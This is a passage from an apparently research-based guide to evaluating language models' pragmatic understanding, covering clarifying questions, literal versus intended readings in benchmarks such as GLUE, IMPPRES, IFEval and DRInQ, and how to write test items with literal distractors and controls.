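How often assistants actually ask is a separate matter, which tests over several turns can measure.

### How questions change the way people check answers

The formula also assumes that a question has no effect on what the user does with the answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested this assumption with two groups of 90 people recruited online. Each person worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or planning a night in New York. Every decision had three parts, each combining a firm requirement with a preference that the instructions left open. In one scenario, participants had to get a smart lock installed within a week but could choose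 whether to do it themselves or have someone else do it.

One group received the assistant's answer immediately. The other group first answered two questions, which covered the open preferences in two of the three parts, then received an answer that respected their choices. The researchers had written all the answers in advance, at about 200 words each. Each person saw three answers, of which one met every requirement and two broke one requirement each. A faulty answer might recommend a lock that people can fit themselves, as required, but that takes two weeks to arrive. Participants could find the fault by comparing the answer with the requirements on their screen.

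| Measure | No questions | Two questions | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the answer | 80.7 s | 55.0 s | .003 |
| Sound answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | .039 |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | .034 |
| "The assistant understood" my needs (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | .020 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | .043 |
| Felt need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | .009 |

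These effects are small to medium, at 0.54 standard deviations for reading time, 0.38 for acceptance across all answers, and around 0.3 for satisfaction. Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for sound answers and 13 for faulty ones, so the questions made people more likely to accept an answer but not much better at telling sound answers from faulty ones. Ratings of trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups, so a survey of trust alone would have missed the change.

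People who were asked questions may have accepted more faulty answers partly because the answers fit their preferences, and not only because they were careless. In the group without questions, the researchers chose the open preferences at random, so people could reject an answer because they disliked its choices, without noticing that it broke a requirement. People correctly described the fault in 30% of faulty answers with questions and 38% without, but that difference could be due to chance (p = .14).

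A comparison within the group that answered questions gives stronger evidence that people checked less. They accepted 60% of faulty answers when a question had covered the faulty part, against 43% when it had not. The 43% is close to the other group's 39%, so most of the extra acceptance came from parts that people had already discussed with the assistant. They also described the fault less often in those parts, in 23% of cases against 37%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may treat a part as settled once the assistant has asked about it and used their reply.

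The design cannot show whether the question or the tailored answer causes this, because the two always came together. A study could separate them by tailoring some answers to preferences that users had volunteered. The participants also had little at stake, since a poor choice of lock had no consequences for them. The result still affects when an assistant should ask. Suppose one answer in five contains a fault unrelated to the question, and accepting it wastes 20 minutes of the user's time. If a question makes people 13 points more likely to accept the fault, asking adds 0.2 × 0.13 × 20, or about half a minute, to the time the question already takes. The assistant should then ask only when its guess is less than about 92% likely to be right, rather than 95%.

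An assistant can reduce this hidden drawback by taking extra care to check the parts it has asked about. Zheng and colleagues also propose that it tell users which requirements it has checked and which parts still depend on assumptions.

### Why the right policy differs between domains

How much a wrong guess matters also depends on the kind of conversation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that each domain of conversation has its own purpose, which determines its norms. Scientists talk mainly to establish what is true, so they value accuracy, evidence and a clear line between fact and opinion. People who tell stories together want something original and pleasing, and truth in the ordinary sense hardly matters. An assistant playing a character may voice feelings or make promises, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think it should otherwise mostly avoid.

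The same request can call for different responses depending on its context. Suppose a user pastes in a page with gaps in a table and writes "fill in the missing measurements". If the page comes from a short story about a chemist, any plausible numbers will do, and asking about each one would be tiresome. If it comes from a laboratory report, invented numbers would be fabricated data, so the assistant should ask for the real ones or leave the gaps. An evaluator who doesn't specify where the page came from has no basis for marking either reply wrong.

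Standards for what to say can vary even within a single domain. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a journal article must support its claims, while a school textbook may simplify and scientists who are thinking aloud may share hunches. Their argument is philosophical and limited to English-language conversation, and they did not test how users react. They expect many real conversations to cross the boundaries they draw between domains. A novelist, for instance, may ask for a murder scene in a laboratory and want the boiling point of ether to be correct. The assistant should then look up that number and can invent the rest.

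## How to tell whether a benchmark tests only literal meaning

Every benchmark needs an answer key, and whoever writes the key chooses between the literal and the intended reading wherever the two differ, often without noticing. An evaluator can find out which reading won by looking at twenty or so actual items and asking four questions about each:

1. Could someone who knows only what sentences mean answer the item? Imagine a solver with a perfect dictionary, a perfect grammar and all the facts the subject requires, who never wonders why anyone says anything. If this solver would get full marks, the item does not test pragmatics.
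2. Would another context change the right answer? Keep the words and change the speaker, the place, the previous turn or the purpose. If the answer stays the same, the item tests literal meaning or knowledge. If it changes, the item should state the context. An item that doesn't has a key that rests on a context only its writer knew.
3. Is there a user with a goal? An item with nobody in it leaves the solver little to infer.
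4. Who fixed the answer key, and by what instruction? A logician who marks what strictly follows and a volunteer who marks what a normal reader would conclude can label the same two sentences differently.

The first question settles many items in seconds. The fourth takes longest because the answer tends to be in an appendix, but it can show that an item that looked pragmatic tests only literal meaning.

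### The audit applied to four items

| Item | Would the literal solver get it? | Would another context change the answer? | Is there a user with a goal? | Who fixed the key? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does "Jo didn't eat all of the cake" follow from "Jo ate some of the cake"? | Only if the key is literal | Yes, and the item gives no context | No | Linguists, who wrote two keys |
| How alike are "A man is slicing a tomato" and "Someone is cutting up a tomato", from 1 to 5? | Yes | Hardly | No | Human raters |
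| "Write a recipe for tiramisu. Do not use any word more than once." | Yes | Not the score | Perhaps for the recipe | A short program |
| Which hormone lowers blood sugar: insulin, glucagon, cortisol or adrenaline? | Yes, with the biology | No | No | The examiner |

The cake item is an example of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The literal solver answers "neutral", because Jo may have finished the cake. Someone who draws the usual inference from "some" to "not all" answers "entailment". If the speaker left the party early, even a pragmatic reader should answer "neutral". *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) introduced IMPPRES, a test set of such pairs, each with both a logical and a pragmatic label. For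 example, "Jo ate some of the cake" follows logically from "Jo ate all of the cake", but under the pragmatic labels the two sentences contradict each other.

The tomato sentences are in the style of GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing English tasks into a single score. One task asks for a rating of how similar two sentences are, with most sentences taken from headlines, captions and inference data. Two others ask whether two sentences, or two questions from the website Quora, are "semantically equivalent", which is an instruction to ignore purpose. "How can I fall asleep faster?" and "Why do I lie awake at night?" are different questions by that standard, though the same answer might satisfy both askers.

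Tests of precise instruction following, such as IFEval, use templates that a program can check, for example a word limit, a required keyword or an answer in capitals. IFEval has 25 templates and about 540 instructions, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced IFBench, a harder successor with 58 new constraints and 300 prompts. They took real users' requests to a chatbot and added constraints that annotators had checked were compatible, so usually no user wanted the constraint. A program that counts the words in a reply also cannot take into account who asked or why. FollowBench, a related test that does include constraints about the situation, uses a language model as judge.

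Exam questions depend least on context, and the examiner already knows the answer and doesn't need it for anything. But exams have their own convention of reading sentences literally. Given "True or false: some mammals are warm-blooded", a pupil who answers "false" because all mammals are warm-blooded loses the mark for reading "some" as "some but not all", which is often what people mean by it in conversation. Candidates learn to ignore the maxim of Quantity in exams, and an assistant that has practised on exams may learn the same habit.

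### Leaving the skill out, or marking it wrong

Suppose two assistants have all the facts they need for a 100-item test. One always answers according to the intended meaning and the other always answers literally. If the two readings agree on every item, both assistants score 100 and the test doesn't measure the difference between them. If the readings differ on ten items and the answer key follows the literal one, the assistant that recovers the intended meaning scores 90 and the literal one scores 100.

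Most exam questions and similarity pairs don't test pragmatics, which does no harm as long as nobody treats a high score as evidence of pragmatic competence. A benchmark that marks the pragmatic answer wrong is worse, because developers who train on it, or customers who use it to choose an assistant, will end up with a more literal one.

Parts of an instruction test can check only literal meaning. For example, a user might write "Only answer yes or no: does the last train leave at 23:40?" on a day when engineering works have cancelled that train. A considerate clerk would say "Yes, but not tonight." A program checking for a bare "yes" or "no" would fail that reply and pass "yes", which could leave the user stranded.

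Pyatkin and colleagues studied the effects of training that rewards such checks. Asked for a tiramisu recipe without repeated words, many models favour the recipe, whereas models trained on constraints tend to favour the constraint. Neither choice is right without more context, since a user who typed that request might be playing a word game and care most about the constraint. After this training, a small open model, Tülu 3 8B, rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. More worryingly, its score on AlpacaEval, an automatic comparison of open-ended replies, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. On MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, it fell only from 68.7 to 66.4. AlpacaEval reflects many qualities besides pragmatics, so the lower score doesn't show that pragmatic skill in particular declined. Pyatkin and colleagues blame over-optimisation and suggest also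 rewarding replies for the quality that people prefer.

None of this makes a literal benchmark useless. A developer whose software reads the assistant's output needs exactly what IFEval measures.

### How the criticism of GLUE arose

The argument that popular benchmarks were too literal took shape when models began to beat them. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reports that the best average score on GLUE rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 in May 2019. It estimates human performance at 87.1, based on crowd workers who had learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. Models soon passed that score, and then passed the human score on GLUE's harder successor, by 91.3 to 89.8 in June 2023. *On General Language Understanding* (2023) offers two explanations, that machines had achieved general language understanding or that the tests had missed part of it. By then most researchers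 had accepted the second.

Sileo, Van-de-Cruys and colleagues (2019), in *Discourse-Based Evaluation of Language Understanding*, regarded GLUE as a test of semantics because three of its nine tasks concern similarity of meaning and four are forms of inference. They illustrated what they thought was missing with the sentence "You're standing on my foot." A model could infer that the hearer is standing on part of the speaker's body and that someone is touching the speaker, yet fail to infer that the speaker wants the hearer to move. They also doubted that similarity ratings have clear correct answers, since nobody knows how raters weigh meaning against style or against a sentence's role in a conversation.

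As an alternative, the researchers collected eleven existing datasets about the use of language. The tasks include labelling speech acts in telephone calls and meetings, saying how one sentence relates to the next, spotting sarcasm on internet forums, and judging how persuasive an argument is. To find out whether practice at inference helps with such tasks, they took BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, trained it further on one large dataset, and then trained and tested it on each of the eleven. The large datasets they tried included MNLI, which has 433,000 inference pairs, and Discovery and DisSent, which train a model to guess which connecting word or phrase, such as "however", originally joined two sentences.

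The team reran the experiment for the version they published as Sileo, Van de Cruys and colleagues (2022), in *A Pragmatics-Centered Evaluation Framework for Natural Language Understanding*, and the scores changed:

| Extra training for BERT | Average, 2019 | Sarcasm, 2019 | Average, 2022 | Sarcasm, 2022 | GLUE, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | 76.2 | 61.8 | 77.1 | 74.7 |
| MNLI (inference) | 65.6 | 71.7 | 61.7 | 73.4 | 77.0 |
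| Discovery (174 connectives) | 67.0 | 75.5 | 62.4 | 76.7 | 75.0 |
| DisSent (15 connectives) | 64.7 | 64.7 | 62.0 | 74.9 | 75.1 |

The 2022 averages are lower partly because that version's scoring of the speech-act tasks gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. In both versions, training on inference barely changed the average and made sarcasm detection worse. In the 2022 version it also raised the GLUE score by 2.3 points, so a developer watching only GLUE would have seen clear progress.

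Sileo and colleagues suggested that inference training may have made BERT attend more to literal content. Their table weakens this explanation, because training on DisSent, which is about how people connect sentences, hurt sarcasm detection even more in 2019. Long training on any other task may make a model forget some of what it knew. Discovery's advantage shrank from 1.5 points to 0.6 in the rerun, not much more than the variation between runs. And on the one task that rated how much a sentence leaves unsaid, MNLI training helped slightly (72.1 to 73.9). The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a gain on GLUE did not carry over to these other tasks. BERT is also far weaker than the models in today's assistants, so the scores are only of historical interest.

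Not all of the eleven datasets pass the audit. Sileo and colleagues acknowledge that what a speaker is doing with an utterance often depends on the previous turn, but they removed the previous turns from the speech-act tasks for simplicity. A model that sees only "well, a little different, actually" has to label it without knowing what the speaker was answering.

### The reply that inference was never purely literal

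Defenders of inference tests can answer that "entailment" never meant strict logical entailment. GLUE took one of its tasks from Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE), a series of competitions that began in the mid-2000s. The RTE organisers define one text as entailing another if a typical human reader of the first would conclude that the second is most likely true, given a shared understanding of language and ordinary background knowledge.

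That definition counts implicatures as entailments. Korman, Mack and colleagues, in *Defining Textual Entailment*, give the example "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived". Strictly, the sentence would be true if everyone had survived, but readers conclude that some passengers died, so the RTE definition counts this as an entailment. They see this as an advantage, but found that the definition counts too much as entailment. A reader of "Lions are dangerous" can conclude "I am reading something right now", and a reader of "All your base are belong to us" can conclude that its author is not a native speaker. They therefore require that a reader be justified in inferring one proposition from the other, rather than from its wording or the fact of reading it.

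It is debatable whether their repair keeps all implicatures. On Grice's account, readers infer "some died" because the writer said "most" when "all" was available, which is a fact about the wording. Small changes in a definition can matter a great deal, because annotators follow instructions based on it and their labels become the answer key.

In 2005 Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch asked whether anyone could define or circumscribe the kind of inference that RTE tested. They wanted to separate entailments from implicatures and from conclusions that rest on knowledge of the world. The computer scientist Christopher Manning replied in a 2006 paper that such inference is hard to circumscribe, but "you know it when you see it". In the abstract of a talk that April, *Robust Textual Inference*, he described the task as drawing conclusions from a text as a human would, with whatever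 common sense that takes. Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen answered in *Circumscribing is not excluding* that a test can include every kind of inference and still label each one.

Researchers mostly adopted Manning's view. Teaching slides from Stanford (2012) describe the task as an intuitive notion of inference, "not strict logic", and later datasets kept the commonsense definition, largely because it let untrained people write the labels. But the linguists' proposal would have been more useful to an evaluator, because a single label based on what people would conclude gives one score, which doesn't show whether a model fails at logic, implicature or general knowledge.

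Wang and colleagues also expected inference pairs to test more than literal meaning, including "pragmatic reasoning with world knowledge". They wrote 1,100 extra pairs for diagnosing errors and tagged them by phenomenon under word meaning, sentence structure, logic and knowledge. None of these categories covers implicature or speech acts. The inference-pair format alone doesn't show that a benchmark tests only literal meaning, since Ma and colleagues list several tests of pragmatics that use it.

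### What inference-trained models picked up

The defenders are right that inference labels allow for pragmatics, but MNLI has too few clear cases of pragmatic inference for its score to measure pragmatic skill. Jeretič and colleagues gave 200 MNLI pairs to three experts in semantics and pragmatics. At least two of the three agreed on only 8 presuppositions and 3 implicatures. Counting every pair that at least one expert had marked raised the total to 42% of the sample, but a model could reliably have learned pragmatic inference from the label in only 42 of the 200 pairs. Nearly all of these were loose inferences from general knowledge.

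Jeretič and colleagues then tested whether a model trained on MNLI draws implicatures anyway. Their dataset, IMPPRES, contains more than 25,000 sentence pairs, which a program generated from linguists' templates. Its implicature pairs include controls, such as "all" against "none", for which the literal and pragmatic labels are the same. A model that fails the controls has not understood the words, so its other answers are not evidence of whether it draws implicatures.

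Of the three models tested, only BERT passed all the controls. On pairs with "some" and "all", 55% of its answers matched the pragmatic labels, 36% matched the logical ones and 9% matched neither. Its answers were more pragmatic when the word that triggers the inference came in the first sentence, and less so when a sentence contained a negation. BERT also inferred from "Jo's cat yawned" that Jo has a cat, and usually kept this presupposition when the sentence became a question. But it almost never concluded from "Both flowers that bloomed died" that exactly two flowers had bloomed.

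MNLI has so few examples of these inferences that BERT had probably learned them earlier, from ordinary text whose writers expected readers to make them. IMPPRES also showed that BERT treated "or" and "and" as synonyms, and likewise "good" and "excellent", despite scoring 86.6% on MNLI. Its MNLI score was therefore a poor guide even to how well it handled the literal meanings of common words.

### Conditionals in 2025 models

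*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) tested both the literal and the intended readings of sentences with "if", comparing 25 models with 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In standard logic, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50" is false only if Paul mows the lawn and does not get €50. It leaves open what happens if he does not mow it, though most people take it to mean that he will then get no money. By contrast, listeners can take "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven" to mean that the pizza is there whether or not John is hungry.

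In the critical items, the condition was false. Participants read that the lawn had not been mowed, and then had to say whether, based on what Mary said, Paul got €50. In the other version, they read that John was not hungry and had to say whether there was pizza in the oven.

| Reading of "if", or who answered | Did Paul get €50? | Is there pizza in the oven? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict logic | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
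| Answer key (the enriched reading) | No | Yes |
| "If" taken as "if and only if" | No | No |
| People who gave the keyed answer | More than 88% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, keyed answers | 97% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, keyed answers | 11% | 3% |

The models did as well as people when the condition was true, so they could handle the literal logic there. On the critical items they did much worse than people, and most followed one of two patterns. Twelve applied strict logic: GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-oss 120b, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-v3.1, Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6, Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro and Virtuoso Large. Eight treated every "if" as "if and only if": GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 Fast, Kimi K2, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 32B and Nemotron Nano 9B. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 4B and Phi-4 Reasoning Plus were less consistent, Falcon 7B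 tended to say yes to everything, and DistilBERT, a small older model, got nothing right.

Morosi and colleagues conclude that the models are good at literal meaning but still behind people in pragmatics. Their answer key makes this conclusion less certain, because it gives credit only for the answer that includes the implied meaning. A model that answers "we can't tell from what Mary said" gets zero, even though the question is about what is true "based on what Mary says" and Paul may have earned the money by weeding the flower beds. If an employer asked an assistant whether Paul had already been paid, that cautious reply would be the best one. On the pizza items, 43% of people's answers didn't match the key either, so a model with a perfect score would not be answering as people do.

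The eight "if and only if" models failed more clearly. They concluded that there was no pizza because John isn't hungry, which neither logic nor any sensible reading of Mary's remark supports. But they matched the answer key on the question about Paul, and some came close to human accuracy overall. The cautious models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, scored worse, so some models that misread the sentence ranked above others that inferred nothing beyond what it states.

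The researchers gave the models only the question, so the study shows which reading the models chose, not whether they could find the other one. A follow-up could ask what Mary meant, or give the questioner a goal, such as John deciding whether to cook. Models that then gave the enriched answer would have the skill but default to the literal reading, which a developer could change with instructions. The tests ran in October and November 2025 on models that developers have since replaced. Results from the same autumn were more favourable in *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025), a study of pragmatic understanding in Slovene, where the best models were on average at or near human level.

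### Whether literal skill predicts pragmatic skill

An evaluator would not need to check whether a benchmark tests only literal meaning if models with high literal scores also had high pragmatic scores. To find out, researchers would need to test several dozen models on literal and pragmatic items that share a format and, as far as possible, the same sentences. Each pragmatic item would have to state its context, and its answer key would have to be based on how people answer in that context. The correlation between the two scores would show how well one predicts the other.

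A high figure could still mislead, because newer and larger models tend to do better at everything. Write L for the literal score, P for the pragmatic score and G for a measure of general ability, and r for the correlation between any two of them. The correlation that remains between L and P after allowing for G is

(r(L,P) − r(L,G) × r(P,G)) / √((1 − r(L,G)²) × (1 − r(P,G)²)).

If L and P correlate at 0.70 and each correlates with G at 0.80, the correlation between L and P after controlling for G is (0.70 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.17. The literal test would then add almost nothing to what the evaluator could guess from the model's general strength.

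Nobody seems to have published this correlation for current models. In 2019, Sileo and colleagues proposed measuring the link between GLUE and their own tasks, and their 2022 paper has enough data for a rough estimate. Across the paper's seven versions of BERT, average GLUE and pragmatic scores correlate at about −0.16. With only seven points, the true value could be between about −0.8 and 0.7, and seven variants of one model are weak evidence about models in general.

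*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports the closest measurement for modern models, a correlation of 0.68 across models between pragmatic accuracy and theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. Each score accounts for a little under half of the variation in the other. A literal test might predict pragmatic accuracy less well, because theory of mind is closely related to pragmatics. Larger models also did better in both domains, and the correlation is not adjusted for model size.

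A single correlation between literal and pragmatic scores may not be enough. *PILAPS* (2026), a test of eight pragmatic phenomena in English and Mandarin, found that models did worse on extended dialogues than on constructed examples, and that their results varied between the two languages. A literal score might therefore predict how a model handles textbook implicatures in English but not how it handles a long conversation in Mandarin. The correlation also needs to hold among the few models being compared. By 2025 many models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some small ones with only two billion parameters. When all the candidates have nearly the same literal score, it can't separate them, however strong the correlation is across models in general.

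## Writing test items that a literal reader gets wrong

When the assistants being compared have similar scores on literal meaning, an evaluator needs items that a literal reader gets wrong. The usual format is a short scene that ends with a person's remark, followed by a question and a few options. One option gives the intended meaning, another (the literal distractor) gives the literal meaning and is wrong, and the rest catch other mistakes. The set also needs control items whose literal reading is correct, because otherwise a model that looks for hidden meaning everywhere would get full marks.

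### Building one item

Test writers should first choose a phenomenon where a misreading would leave a user worse off, such as requests phrased as questions. The inference from "some" to "not all" is a poor choice here, though popular with test writers, because linguists disagree about it and a model's answer can depend on its settings. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) compared the answers of 40 open models with and without "thinking" first. In 30 of them, thinking made the reading of "some", "or" or both more literal. Qwen3-8B, for example, gave the pragmatic reading of "some" 28 percentage points less often with thinking.

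The utterance needs at least two believable readings, so that the context has something to decide. "Isn't the second paragraph a bit long?" will do. People type this when they want a paragraph cut, and also when they want a second opinion. Two contexts then reverse the right answer:

| | Cover-letter version | Essay version |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Marta asked the assistant to write a cover letter for a job she wants. It has just sent her a draft. | Marta is marking a pupil's essay. She has pasted it in to talk over her comments before writing them in the margin. |
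| Utterance | "Isn't the second paragraph a bit long?" | The same |
| Question | What does Marta want the assistant to do next? | The same |
| A. Send her a version with that paragraph cut down | Correct | Wrong, since the text is the pupil's |
| B. Say whether it agrees with her about the paragraph | Literal distractor | Correct |
| C. Start the whole text again, because she is disappointed with it | Reads too much into the remark | Reads too much into the remark |
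| D. Make the second paragraph a bit longer | Repeats her words but reverses the point | Repeats her words but reverses the point |

Options A and B deliberately share only the word "paragraph" with the utterance. *PILAPS* suggests that models favour literal options partly because these tend to overlap with the utterance, so a literal distractor that repeats the speaker's words may catch word-matching instead of literal reading. Option D is meant to catch word-matching separately.

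A language model can help think up wrong options. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) found in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* that language models reliably proposed suitable alternative expressions and interpretations, but were worse at judging them by theoretical criteria. A sensible approach is to have a model suggest options and people choose among them.

The context is the hardest part to get right, because it must settle the answer without giving it away. Suppose the cover-letter version also said that the employer accepts 300 words and that the draft has 340. Option A would then be more certain, but a model could choose it without reading what Marta typed. An evaluator can find such leaks by hiding parts of the item and seeing whether a model still answers correctly:

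- With the context hidden, nobody should be able to tell whether A or B is right.
- With the utterance hidden, no option should stand out.
- With both hidden, any success comes from the options themselves, for instance because the right one is always the longest.

The last step is to try the item on people. If several of them choose B in the cover-letter version, the writer needs to add another detail to the context or drop the item.

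The two versions work best as a pair, with a point only for getting both right. A model that always answers A, or always B, would score 50% if the versions were scored separately, but it scores zero on the pair. A model that guesses at random among the four options gets both right one time in 16.

### Gathering existing items

Few evaluators have time to write hundreds of items this way. According to Ma and colleagues, test builders either collect existing material and label the pragmatic phenomena in it, or generate sentences that fit a pattern linguists have described. Most build on existing datasets.

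Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues (2024) did this on a large scale in *PUB*, the Pragmatics Understanding Benchmark. It has fourteen multiple-choice tasks and about 28,000 questions, some 6,100 of which they created.

| What the model has to do | Tasks | Source of the material |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise an indirect answer, or work out whether it means yes, no or something in between | 3 | Circa, with new annotations for one task |
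| Choose the implied meaning of the last answer in a dialogue | 1 | GRICE |
| Decide whether a speaker agrees or is being sarcastic | 2 | FigQA |
| Choose the meaning of a figurative sentence, with or without a hint | 3 | FLUTE |
| Decide what follows from a sentence that carries an implicature or presupposition | 2 | IMPPRES and NOPE |
| Judge whether a dialogue takes something for granted | 1 | New |
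| Work out what words such as "here" and "you" refer to | 1 | GRICE |
| Say what a stand-in word refers to, as in "The chisel sculpted the masterpiece" | 1 | New |

Such a collection gives a separate score for each phenomenon, and evaluators can use the same material in several ways, which can expose shallow methods. In the tasks on figurative sentences, models chose between two meanings. A hint that explained the correct meaning, and so shared words with it, improved their scores. When the hint explained the wrong meaning, the models' accuracy fell by about 20% on average, while people's scores hardly changed. In one sentence, a former slave "tasted freedom shortly before she died". Given a hint about people who die before getting something, Llama 2 concluded that she had never been free. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores no longer matter much, but a misleading hint is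 still an easy way to check whether a model has understood a sentence.

Several of the fourteen tasks offer only two options, such as "valid" and "invalid". That leaves no room for a literal distractor, so a wrong answer doesn't show what kind of mistake the model made.

### Fixing the question and changing the scene

A model that has learned what people usually mean by "Have you done your homework?" can often answer without considering who is asking. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) removes this shortcut by keeping each question fixed and varying its context. A stern father who asks the homework question while his daughter is playing a computer game means that she should stop and do her homework. A panicked student who asks her classmates is admitting that she hasn't finished hers. A teaching assistant who asks after noticing that he set the wrong assignment is expressing regret that anyone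 did it.

They built the items in six steps:

1. They picked 30 everyday questions by hand, and GPT-4o expanded these to 300.
2. GPT-4o wrote down what each question would mean without any context.
3. From a list of 23 intents, such as scolding, promising and apologising, they ranked the others by how far each was from that plain meaning.
4. For each pairing of question and intent, GPT-4o wrote three contexts, each with the comment that the question would imply there. It could decline if the pairing made no sense. Nobody promises anything by asking about homework, for example.
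5. They dropped contexts in which the implied comment was too close to the plain meaning. Each remaining item got five options: the comment for that context, the plain meaning, and comments from the same question's other contexts.
6. They showed the items to 62 people recruited online and kept an item only if at least four out of five chose the same answer. This left 819.

Step 5 produces good wrong options, because nearly every one of them would be right in another scene. Step 6 turned out to be essential. In a harder subset of 400 items, which Arai and Ren selected partly because people and GPT-4o disagreed, the people's choice matched the answer GPT-4o had intended only 27% of the time, compared with 94% for the other items. An evaluator who relied on GPT-4o's key would have marked many sensible answers wrong.

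On the harder items, people scored 88% on average, compared with 67% for OpenAI's o3, 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62% for GPT-5 and 45% for GPT-5-nano. The human score is partly a result of the test's design, because the four-out-of-five rule guarantees an average of at least 80%.

Many of the models' mistakes came from reading too much into a scene. In one item, an older sibling "confidently" asks a younger one struggling with heavy groceries whether to carry some of them. People took this as a kind offer, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Arai and Ren therefore tried prompting models to avoid conclusions the scene doesn't support, to assume good intentions, or to consider the question, the context and the speaker's intent in turn. On the full set, GPT-5-nano rose from 41% to 73% and GPT-5-mini from 71% to 81%. The larger models' scores barely changed, and GPT-4o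 still scored highest at about 82%.

The simplest explanation is that the small models could draw many of these inferences but needed prompting to do so. Some of GPT-5-nano's gain may instead come from an unreliable starting score, since it scored 41% on the full set but 45% on the hard items alone. Arai and Ren also wrote the prompts to counter mistakes they had seen on this benchmark, so the gains may be smaller on other tests.

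### Controls for models that read too much into things

A test also needs items that catch over-interpretation, where the reader finds an implied meaning in a remark meant literally. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026), a study of indirect requests that depend on a picture, counts over-interpretation and under-interpretation as separate errors, which a single accuracy figure does not distinguish.

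The larger of the two Slovene benchmarks in *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* has 300 items, a fifth of which are controls where the speaker means just what the words say. People got more than 90% of the controls right. GPT-5 got 97%, so it rarely read hidden meanings into literal statements. A small, 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored roughly as a literal reader would, getting 81% of the controls right but only 27% of the items with metaphor, irony and other breaches of the maxim of Quality.

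The share of controls, the items for which the literal reading is correct, affects how to interpret the total score. If that share is s, a model that always reads literally scores s, and one that never does can score up to 1 − s. In the Slovene set, s = 0.2, so a model that never reads literally could score 80%, close to the human average of about 85%. Averaging the accuracy on controls with the accuracy on the other items solves this, because neither model can then exceed 50%.

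Tests of assistants that listen all the time need a different kind of control item, in which nobody is asking the assistant for anything. For *Omni Demand Understanding*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) built 2,078 scenes with sound, and often video, some of which contain words that sound like a request but aren't one. Of the 14 models they tested, 11 responded to more than half of these false requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best overall, responded to 40.6%. The researchers also showed a model only the user's words from each script, and rejected the script if those words were enough to reveal what the user wanted, or that the user wanted nothing.

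Controls can also show whether a model can do the underlying task. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) had models place coloured blocks on a grid from written instructions, some of which left out a colour or a number. With complete instructions, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were right more than 95% of the time, so an inability to place blocks could not explain their other errors. The incomplete instructions came from two speakers. One left out a detail only when the builder could carry it over from the previous structure. The other left out details carelessly, and carrying them over was right in only 4 of 12 cases. As in Marta's case, the same words called for different actions, but here the models had to learn the difference from experience with each speaker.

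### Testing whether a model withdraws an inference

People also change their minds about what someone meant when the next sentence rules it out. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset in which, for example, somebody asks whether they can help, and a friend replies that she thinks Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. The reply implies that Cai still needs help. She then adds that he must have got round to it by now, which cancels the implication.

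The test measures the probability that a model gives to the implied belief b, written P(b | u) after the utterance u and P(b | u, x) after a further remark x. The model passes if it inferred b from the utterance, P(b | u) > P(not b | u), and the remark then lowered the probability of b, P(b | u, x) < P(b | u). The 271 items include 144 short dialogues, mostly from earlier test sets, and 50 passages from recorded telephone conversations.

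| | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Draws the inference, short dialogues | 91% | 81% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) |
| Draws the inference, telephone calls | 78% | 60% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Draws it and withdraws it, short dialogues | 90% | 76% (Qwen 3 32B Thinking) |
| Draws it and withdraws it, telephone calls | 72% | 40% (Qwen 3 32B Thinking) |

The control remarks strengthened the inference, were irrelevant to it, or cancelled it by denying it outright. On the telephone calls, GPT-5.4 kept its belief after an irrelevant remark 96% of the time, but it responded correctly to strengthening and cancelling remarks only 32% of the time.

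The 32% probably makes GPT-5.4 look worse than it is. For OpenAI's models, the researchers estimated each probability from just ten answers. If all ten already said that the belief was true, no remark could raise the estimate, and a slight loss of confidence might not show up. The pass mark is too easy for open models, whose probabilities the researchers could read directly, because a drop from 99% to 98% counts as a withdrawal. A stricter test would require the model's answer to change.

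An evaluator can add this kind of check to Marta's item with one more line. If she follows her question with "No, leave it, they asked for detail", option A is no longer right in the cover-letter version.

### Conventions that differ by language

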